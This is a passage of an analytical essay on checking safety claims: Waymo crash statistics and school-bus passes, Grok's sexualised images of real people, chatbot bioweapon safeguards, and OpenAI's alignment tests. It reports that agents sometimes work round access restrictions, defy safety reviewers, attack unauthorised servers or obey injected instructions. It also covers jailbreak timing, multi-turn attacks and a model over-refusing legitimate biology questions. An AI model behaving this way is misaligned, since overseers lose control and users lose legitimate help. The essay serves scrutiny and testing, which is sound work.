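Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, first with 7.1 million miles of data and then with 56.7 million. The reviewers did not check the figures released since then, but the result has been stable. Waymo's summary of the 56.7-million-mile paper reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and the figure is now 93%.

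Company authors can still choose which results to show. In June 2025, Waymo refocused its data page on the most severe outcomes, where its advantage is large (Waymo, 2025). It still offers the minor crashes for download, along with the federal report number of every crash it counted, so a critic can repeat the calculation. The serious injuries are harder to check because Waymo classifies them from police reports and lists a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. With only three serious crashes, a few unknown ones could matter. If three more turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

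### The human benchmark

Most of the dispute about these figures concerns the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven few miles on freeways, so the company left out freeway driving for both its cars and human drivers. It took human crash rates from the counties where it operates and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The comparison is fair for those roads, but it doesn't cover country lanes or snow. Waymo also could not adjust for the time of day, because there are no suitable data on when people drive.

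Under-reporting is a bigger problem, because Waymo must report minor crashes that human drivers often settle between themselves. US government researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

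Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked the claim differently. They read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They accepted a judgment if at least two of the three agreed, and settled the remaining cases by discussion. All three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, and they have submitted the study to a journal.

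Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

This result depends heavily on which reports count as crashes. Waymo's driverless cars appear in 372 of the reports the researchers considered. Counting all of them gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the rate for human drivers. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure belonged in a police record gives a rate 88% lower than that of human drivers. The researchers counted those 25 and another 39 doubtful cases. Their judgement also fits the available evidence about police involvement, which the companies noted in 68% of the crashes the researchers considered clearly reportable and 16% of those they rejected.

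In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. The figures differ partly because the first covers all crashes and the second only those with injuries. But the injury crash rates for human drivers also differ widely. Waymo uses 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Teoh and colleagues covered the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo adjusted for them and gave more weight to the busy districts its cars serve.

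A sceptic can combine the figures least favourable to Waymo from both studies. Waymo's own count gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all its cities, including minor injuries that police may never have recorded. The human rate in the insurers' study is 1.49. Waymo still has 55% fewer injury crashes in this comparison, which is unfair to it. Its advantage is very likely real, but the size depends on the benchmark, and I would not read much into the difference between 80% and 90%.

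In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo crashed 3% more often than human drivers. That figure is based on two crashes, so the true rate could have been anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car had nobody in it, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as crashes that caused an injury.

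Comparing driverless cars with the average human driver is a weak test, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance claims offer a partial substitute. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human drivers in recent car models, who make fewer claims than average. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than those drivers. The study is not an independent check, because Swiss Re worked on it with Waymo, but insurance claims do not depend on anyone calling the police.

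Even the insurers' study relies on Waymo for the number of miles. But Waymo's cars would have crashed as often as human drivers only if they had driven about 16 million miles, roughly a third of the 50 million reported.

### Deaths

Waymo counts deaths among serious injuries but does not compare them separately. It says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its 271 million miles almost match RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths and uses a national average that may not suit the streets where Waymo drives.

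In Teoh and colleagues' more local data, human-driven vehicles were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has now driven. If Waymo's cars had been in one, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. If they had been in two, the difference would just miss the usual 95% standard. Waymo's cars had been in none by the end of 2024, but human drivers would have been in only about one over the distance Waymo had driven by then.

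Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that people cause, but the simulations cannot reveal new kinds of mistake that only software would make.

### The federal reporting order

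Outsiders can make these comparisons because of the Standing General Order, issued in 2021 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Companies must report a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A company therefore cannot publish only the months with few crashes. If it omits a crash, the other driver, a passenger or the police may know about it, and NHTSA can investigate.

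At first the order covered almost any physical contact. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Since June 16, 2025, an amended version has set minimum levels of property damage, close to those at which human drivers must call the police. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the earlier crashes they studied too minor for a police report, so the number of reports could fall after the change even if the cars did not improve.

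The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, and a company with a poor record has an obvious reason to withhold that figure. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues also found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, but they could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage.

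Nearly all the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read had passages blacked out, and some were blacked out completely. The database still records each crash, where it happened and how badly anyone was hurt, but readers may not be able to tell what the car did, whose mistake it was or whether the same thing could happen again.

A check against crash records can depend heavily on how the company describes a crash. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, although the car's cameras had recorded it. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false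 report.

With or without the omission, a researcher counting crashes would have recorded one injured pedestrian, in a crash that another driver started. But the omission left out what Cruise's engineers needed to fix, which was that the car had moved off with a person underneath it. Compulsory reporting makes it hard to hide a crash, but the company still writes the account of what happened, so regulators need the original video or another witness to check it.

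### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait when a school bus stops for children, flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The news led the Austin school district to review footage from its own buses' cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's bus drivers had reported no problems with Waymo. By late November the district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars.

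None of them caused a collision, so they do not appear in the crash statistics at all.

Waymo explained the cause in the recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17.

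Waymo then said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and it refused the district's request to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the day. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the correction but omits how many buses the cars met in those tests and how often they waited.

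The district's cameras kept recording new cases. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes one on December 19, in which a Waymo car slowed but did not stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 cases in total. Talk 1370, an Austin radio station, reported another from March 25, which happened while children were boarding.

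The update may still have helped, though the passes had not stopped. The district had found 19 in roughly 13 weeks of school, then 5 more in the next five or six weeks, a fall from about one and a half a week to about one. That fall could easily be chance, but it could also understate a real improvement if Waymo was running more cars by then.

One of the later cases had a different cause from the one Waymo had corrected. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus on January 12. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Even a perfect repair of the original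 fault would not have prevented this. Waymo's evidence addressed only that fault, while the district's cameras measured the outcome regardless of cause.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's point that human drivers are also bad at stopping for school buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the cameras had caught more than 7,000 violations by all vehicles, so Waymo's 24 were about a third of one percent of these. Neither side has published Waymo's share of the traffic around school buses, which is needed to compare its cars with human drivers. If that share was below a third of one percent, Waymo's cars broke this law more often than the average vehicle.

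The district notes, for comparison, that about 98% of drivers who get a ticket never get a second one. This is less damning than it sounds, because one person may rarely meet a stopped school bus, while Waymo's whole fleet runs the same software and meets many. But the comparison does point to a risk specific to such fleets, since a single fault in a software release can affect thousands of cars within weeks.

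On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The agency treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. The faulty software had been in wide use for about two months before the repair, and nearly a year had passed since, so most incidents could fall after the repair even if they had become much rarer. Still, Phil Koopman, a driverless car safety specialist, had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the problem, and the agency's finding supports that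 conclusion.

Waymo says it has significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. But citations are an incomplete measure. When Waymo filed its recall report, it knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, while the Austin district alone had documented 19 passes. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

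In January, Waymo had answered questions about the buses partly by saying that its cars had one-twelfth as many injury crashes with pedestrians as human drivers. This can be true even if the cars are unsafe around school buses. If a Waymo car had passed a bus and seriously injured a child, Waymo's serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and its 95% reduction would have become 93%. An average over 271 million miles helps someone decide whether to take a taxi, but it doesn't show how often the cars wait when a bus's stop arm is out, which a parent at a bus stop needs to know.

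Waymo could answer that by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have met since the last software change, and how many they passed. Waiting for 299 in a row would support a failure rate below 1%. The district could check the passes against its camera footage, but only Waymo can count all the times its cars waited.

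## Chatbot safeguards against abusive images and weapons help

Outsiders can easily check some claims about chatbots. To find out whether a chatbot will make a degrading picture of somebody, a reporter needs only an account and a photograph of a willing colleague. Checking whether a chatbot will help with a biological weapon is much harder, because the tester needs expert knowledge to judge whether an answer is correct, and a correct answer is itself dangerous. Few people outside the AI companies run such tests, so the public depends heavily on the developers and a handful of specialists.

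### Grok and pictures of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late December 2025, its image generator produced as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a 24-hour period, according to an analysis cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Many showed real women without their consent, and some showed children. X first limited image editing to paying users. In January it announced that it had blocked all users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and from generating new images of this kind wherever they are illegal. Ofcom, the British media regulator, called the announcement "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok.

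Nine reporters then tested the curbs for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Because the subjects were the reporters themselves, the test harmed no unsuspecting stranger. The reporters also told Grok that the subjects had not consented, which gave it a clear reason to refuse.

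The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) between January 14 and 16. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28, after Reuters asked the companies for comment, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%).

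The lower rate is weak evidence that xAI had fixed Grok. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap this large at least one time in ten. xAI could have settled the question by describing any changes it had made between the two rounds, but it answered Reuters with a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Even if xAI had improved Grok, it was probably still complying with most requests of this kind, because the 95% interval for the later round starts at about 51%.

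Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it did not respond, gave a generic error or produced pictures of somebody else. Some of these failures may have been due to safeguards and others to ordinary faults, so the compliance rate may make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

Reuters put identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined. Their refusals rule out the excuse that software cannot recognise such requests. The test does not show how often these chatbots refuse harmless photo edits, because every request was abusive.

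X's claim about public posts may still have been true. The Independent reported that Grok's public account no longer produced the earlier flood of sexualised images. But Grok still made such images of real people in most of the cases that Reuters tried, so anyone who took the announcement to mean that it would stop was mistaken.

Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported evidence of what ordinary users were doing with Grok, which the Reuters test could not show. A think tank found that most of the user-generated content it analyzed from mid-January depicted nudity or sexual activity. Calculating a failure rate for the curbs would also require knowing how many of the images showed real people and how many requests Grok refused.

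Regulators kept pressing X after its announcement. California's attorney general ordered X and Grok on January 16 to stop generating non-consensual explicit images, and the European Commission announced an investigation on January 26. In early February, Ofcom was still investigating X "as a matter of the highest priority", and 35 US state attorneys general had asked xAI how it planned to prevent such images.

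According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), researchers at the security company Mindgard could still get prohibited images from Grok in July, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the same prompt. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. A safeguard that fails one time in ten would refuse five attempts in a row 59% of the time, so a few refusals do not contradict Mindgard's result. Mindgard had previously obtained more realistic graphic images from ChatGPT, which had declined all of Reuters' requests in January. Refusing a plain request is easier than resisting someone skilled at defeating safeguards.

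### What developers claim about biological weapons

Developers train chatbots to refuse to help with weapons. They also run classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and can block a dangerous answer before the user sees it. Some developers ban users they suspect of misuse, or pay outsiders to report weaknesses.

A developer can also argue that its model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic said in a September 2026 report on misuse that its older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. It therefore gave them lighter safeguards, aimed mainly at novices who might try to reproduce known weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer give the same assurance for its current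 models, according to myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The company has limited how they answer a wide range of biological questions with both peaceful and harmful uses.

This statement is candid, and it makes tests of the safeguards much more important. A broken safeguard does little damage if the model lacks the knowledge to help, but if the model could help a skilled scientist, the public needs to know how often the safeguard fails and how hard it is to defeat.

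### Refusals and false refusals

The simplest measure is the refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, has a list called BioTIER, with 542 prompts written by experts with doctorates. The prompts cover topics that SecureBio would restrict, risky topics that it would open to verified researchers, and harmless or borderline biology that it would open to everyone. The scores include the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses and the share of harmless prompts that it answers.

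The second score is the share of harmless prompts a model answers, so a low score means many false alarms. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model scored only about 37%, so it would often have failed to answer biologists' legitimate questions. In early November its score rose to 57%. Most of the other models' scores stayed flat over the month, but this jump shows that a refusal rate measured at launch can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly.

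Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also combines the two kinds of error, scoring how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It includes a test with common techniques for getting round refusals. A single score may help a buyer who wants a useful and reasonably safe model, but someone checking a claim about weapons needs the separate rate for each kind of error, since a good record on harmless questions does not compensate for a dangerous answer.

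Anthropic itself criticises reliance on refusal rates. In *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on November 13, 2026, it recommends ways to improve tests and warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model). Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, describes the company's example of conversations about suicide. A model that refuses to discuss suicide would score well on refusals but leave a person in crisis without help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests and withhold only the details that could enable harm. Testers then have to judge the content of an answer, which is harder than counting refusals.

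Testers often use another AI model to judge whether a chatbot's answers are harmful, and this grader can make mistakes. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a grader may rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. If graders often make this mistake, the published failure rate will be too low, however many prompts the testers use. Anthropic recommends checking graders against human experts. It also recommends new and varied questions, because a model that saw the test during training may answer safely only because it recognises the questions.

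Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests that tests of how chatbots affect users' wellbeing include at least 1,000 different single-question items and at least 100 with complex conversations. If the chatbot passes every item, the formula for clean tests rules out failure rates above about 0.3% for 1,000 items and about 3% for 100. Both limits would be too high for weapons help if millions of people can use the model.

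### Single prompts and longer conversations

Anthropic's other main criticism is that many tests stop after one prompt. A model may handle the first message well but give a harmful answer by the fifth. The company therefore recommends simulated conversations in which another AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

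Cisco, which sells security products for AI, measured the difference on 15 models from five companies. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* gives the size of the study as about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks over several turns. These are some of the success rates that Cisco reported:

| Model | Successful attacks with one prompt | Successful attacks over several turns |
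|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models | 2% to 4% | 11% to 16% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |

Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection, and the companies have since released newer models. But the pattern is consistent with other work. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that open-source models gave safe responses 85% to 100% of the time on the first turn, but failed under sustained pressure in ways that single-prompt tests had missed.

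GPT-5.4 looked about as safe as the Claude models when tested with a single prompt, but attacks on it succeeded considerably more often over several turns. A customer who compared only the single-prompt rates would have missed this difference.

Attackers may succeed more often in longer conversations because they gradually change the context, or simply because they get more chances. At GPT-5.4's single-prompt success rate of 2.7%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 24% of the time, close to the 25% that Cisco measured. Cisco's rates alone therefore do not show that gradual persuasion works better than repetition. The distinction matters to engineers choosing a remedy, but either way the single-prompt rate badly understates how often a persistent attacker can succeed.

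### Ten minutes and seven hours

Refusal rates measure how a model responds to attacks that testers have already prepared. Testers can also record how long expert attackers take to find new ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs such tests by arrangement with leading AI companies. Its experts look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many different harmful requests.

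The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that experts found a way around the safeguards in every system they tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time they needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. A publicly known weakness worked on the earlier system, but the experts had to develop a new method for the later one.

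The British government called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The arithmetic is right, but it is weak evidence of a general improvement, because AISI chose one of the most heavily defended subjects for the comparison. Its full results show that some recent systems could still be jailbroken with basic methods, that most other subjects were much less well protected, and that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. AISI found that a model's resistance to attack depended on how much effort the company had put into its defences, and had almost no relationship to how capable the model was. Readers therefore cannot assume that the next model will be safer.

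The comparison also rests on one timing for each system, and luck affects how quickly an expert finds a weakness. If success were purely a matter of luck, with the same chance in every minute of work, two timings that differ by a factor of 42 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio of average times anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because experts don't work purely by luck. AISI's account of the two methods also supports the view that the later system was harder to defeat, but several teams would have to attack each system before anyone could say with confidence how much harder.

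*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what any AI safety test measured and which claims the result supports. AISI measured how long skilled people took to get forbidden answers. AISI warns that this time may not indicate the risk, because the test did not check whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

The same problem affects a result in which nobody breaks the safeguard. Suppose testers attack a model for 3,000 hours and fail. If every hour of work has the same chance of success, the rule of three supports a rate below one break per 1,000 hours. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled people then each spend ten hours attacking the model after release. The test result is compatible with up to ten breaks in those 10,000 hours. If one of those people publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it without having to find their own.

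The number of hours therefore measures the attackers' effort. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how many people will try, how skilled they are, whether they share what they find, and what they could do with the answers. Some factors make the danger smaller than one would assume from the hours alone. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. A real attacker could also be noticed and banned during those seven hours, which isn't a concern for a tester working with the company's permission.

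A related measure is how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to estimate this cost. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This is good evidence that the first two were poorly protected, but it shows only that the other two withstood the effort FAR.AI made. As with DNA providers, an attacker can choose the least protected model.

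AISI's testers continued to succeed after 2025. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The difference from the seven hours in the earlier biology test is not evidence that safeguards had got worse, because hacking and biology have different defences.

### Repairs and gaps

AISI sends its findings to the companies, which try to fix the weaknesses and report back. Repair speed is a useful measure because a safeguard need not be perfect at launch if the company finds and corrects its faults before anyone exploits them.

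On October 26, 2026, SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for biology testing. It found that a version without classifiers rarely refused a set of requests for help evading screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated model refused every request in the set, even without classifiers, and OpenAI released it on November 17. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

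A tester with access only to the finished product would have found nothing wrong. SecureBio could test with the classifiers switched off, so it discovered that the product depended almost entirely on one layer of protection for these requests. The repair shows that OpenAI could respond within a week. The product's refusal of every request in a set OpenAI already knew about is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the repair may have been too narrow to stop similar requests. A new set of requests would test this.

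The layers matter because classifiers are not always on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A company can probably identify its contractors more easily than anonymous members of the public, so the danger per conversation may have been lower. Still, the classifiers screened none of these exchanges, so their detection rate made no difference. Anthropic downgraded its own February assessment as a result.

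Companies also look for misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

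These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, not the share of all misuse caught. If the stronger classifier finds 80% of misuse and self-assessment finds none of the rest, the true detection rate is 62%. The rate could be higher, because Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. This is a success for self-assessment, but it is also evidence that the company's other detectors had gaps.

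Anthropic identified about 35 potentially dangerous research efforts in 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The company could not tell whether the people behind them intended harm, and nobody knows how many others it missed, so the count gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate.

Two cases show how much a block accomplishes. In one, a classifier blocked work on a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved. The operator of the service they had used later regained access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. In the other, safeguards kept a bird flu researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages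 with weaker ones, which the company judged had given only limited help. A test that checked only whether Claude stopped answering would have counted the second case as a failure, even though the safeguards had blocked access to the most useful models.

### The laboratory trial

Whether limited help matters depends on what people can do with it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what novices could do with help from AI models in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each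 had up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial did not test those safeguards. It measured how much a novice could gain without them, which a refusal rate cannot show.

Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had registered this as their main outcome before the trial began. They found no evidence that AI helped novices finish the sequence. But with only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

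The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI gave some help. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling the tasks was reasonable, but the result deserves less weight than a preplanned analysis.

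These models could probably have helped more than they did. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to analyse. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A determined person with more practice might have got more help from the same models. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a complete project. Someone without these advantages would have had a harder time, and might also have had to get past DNA order screening.

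AISI found a larger effect at the earlier stage of planning, where non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. The two results are compatible, because people can write a good plan without having the manual skill to carry it out. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the cell culture task. AISI has not published enough detail to explain the difference, and heavier users may have been more motivated.

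The trial therefore supports the limited claim that the models of mid-2025, even without classifiers, did not enable many novices to complete difficult virology work within eight weeks. This is useful evidence against the fear that anyone with a chatbot could make a virus. It does not show that the models were safe to give to trained scientists, who already have the skills that most of the participants lacked.

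The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the trial, for less than a week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic also says it can no longer rule out serious help from its current models, which is another reason not to cite the trial as an assurance about them.

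A repeat with current models would have to be much larger. If 6.6% of novices still succeed without AI, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab might be able to pay for that. It has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Researchers could learn more from fewer people by registering progress through individual steps as the main outcome, because many more participants complete a step than the whole sequence.

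## Tests of whether an AI model behaves as intended

Safeguards against weapons help and abusive images are meant to stop users from misusing a model. AI models can also do harm that no user asked for, especially when they work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. For example, an agent that can't open a locked file may look for somebody else's password. Developers give assurances that their models won't do such things. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the new model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A model is aligned to the extent that it does what the people responsible for it intend and respects the limits they set.

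A claim that an AI model behaves as intended has to hold in situations nobody has tried, because users will soon think of tasks that the developer did not. No test can sample those situations directly. The formula for clean tests doesn't help much here, because 3,000 runs without a failure let a tester rule out a failure rate above 0.1% only for situations like the ones in the test. Airport screeners will see much the same bags next month as this month, but an AI agent may soon have tools and tasks that did not exist when its developer tested it.

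Testers have to argue that good behaviour in the situations they tried will carry over to others. They can check part of this argument by writing new tests after training ends, so the model cannot have been trained on them. A model that passes has probably learned something more general than its training examples. But the new tests still reflect the same developer's idea of what might go wrong.

A critical review, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, asks how OpenAI defines "aligned" and why it thinks Astra is more aligned than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's published alignment tests compare Astra with earlier OpenAI models, so at most they support a claim that Astra is more aligned than those models.

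### How OpenAI measures alignment

In *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026, OpenAI accepts that it cannot test a model in every possible environment. It combines fixed tests, observation of models at work, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour.

A fixed test is a set of tasks, with defined criteria for success, that the company repeats on each new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, describes several. In one, the model is doing office work when it encounters a restriction such as an "access denied" error, and it fails if it looks for a way around it. In another, an automated safety reviewer has just blocked one of the model's actions, and the model fails if it tries again or bypasses the reviewer. OpenAI wrote both tests after it finished training Astra.

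A third test gives the model an extremely hard hacking exercise and leaves a weakness in a nearby server outside the exercise. The model can get the answer by attacking that server, but it has no authorisation to do so. The last test in the table presents a browsing agent with a message board containing improper instructions, such as to disclose private information.

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
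|---|---|---|
| Works round a restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Defies the safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Attacks the off-limits server | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows the improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

Astra did much better than its predecessor, and OpenAI ran the tests without the finished product's extra safeguards. The zeros are less informative than they look. The hacking test used only two planted services, so repeating it many times reveals little about how Astra would behave in other situations. OpenAI itself warns that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

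Fixed tests also check only for failures that the developer already knows about. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and released to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

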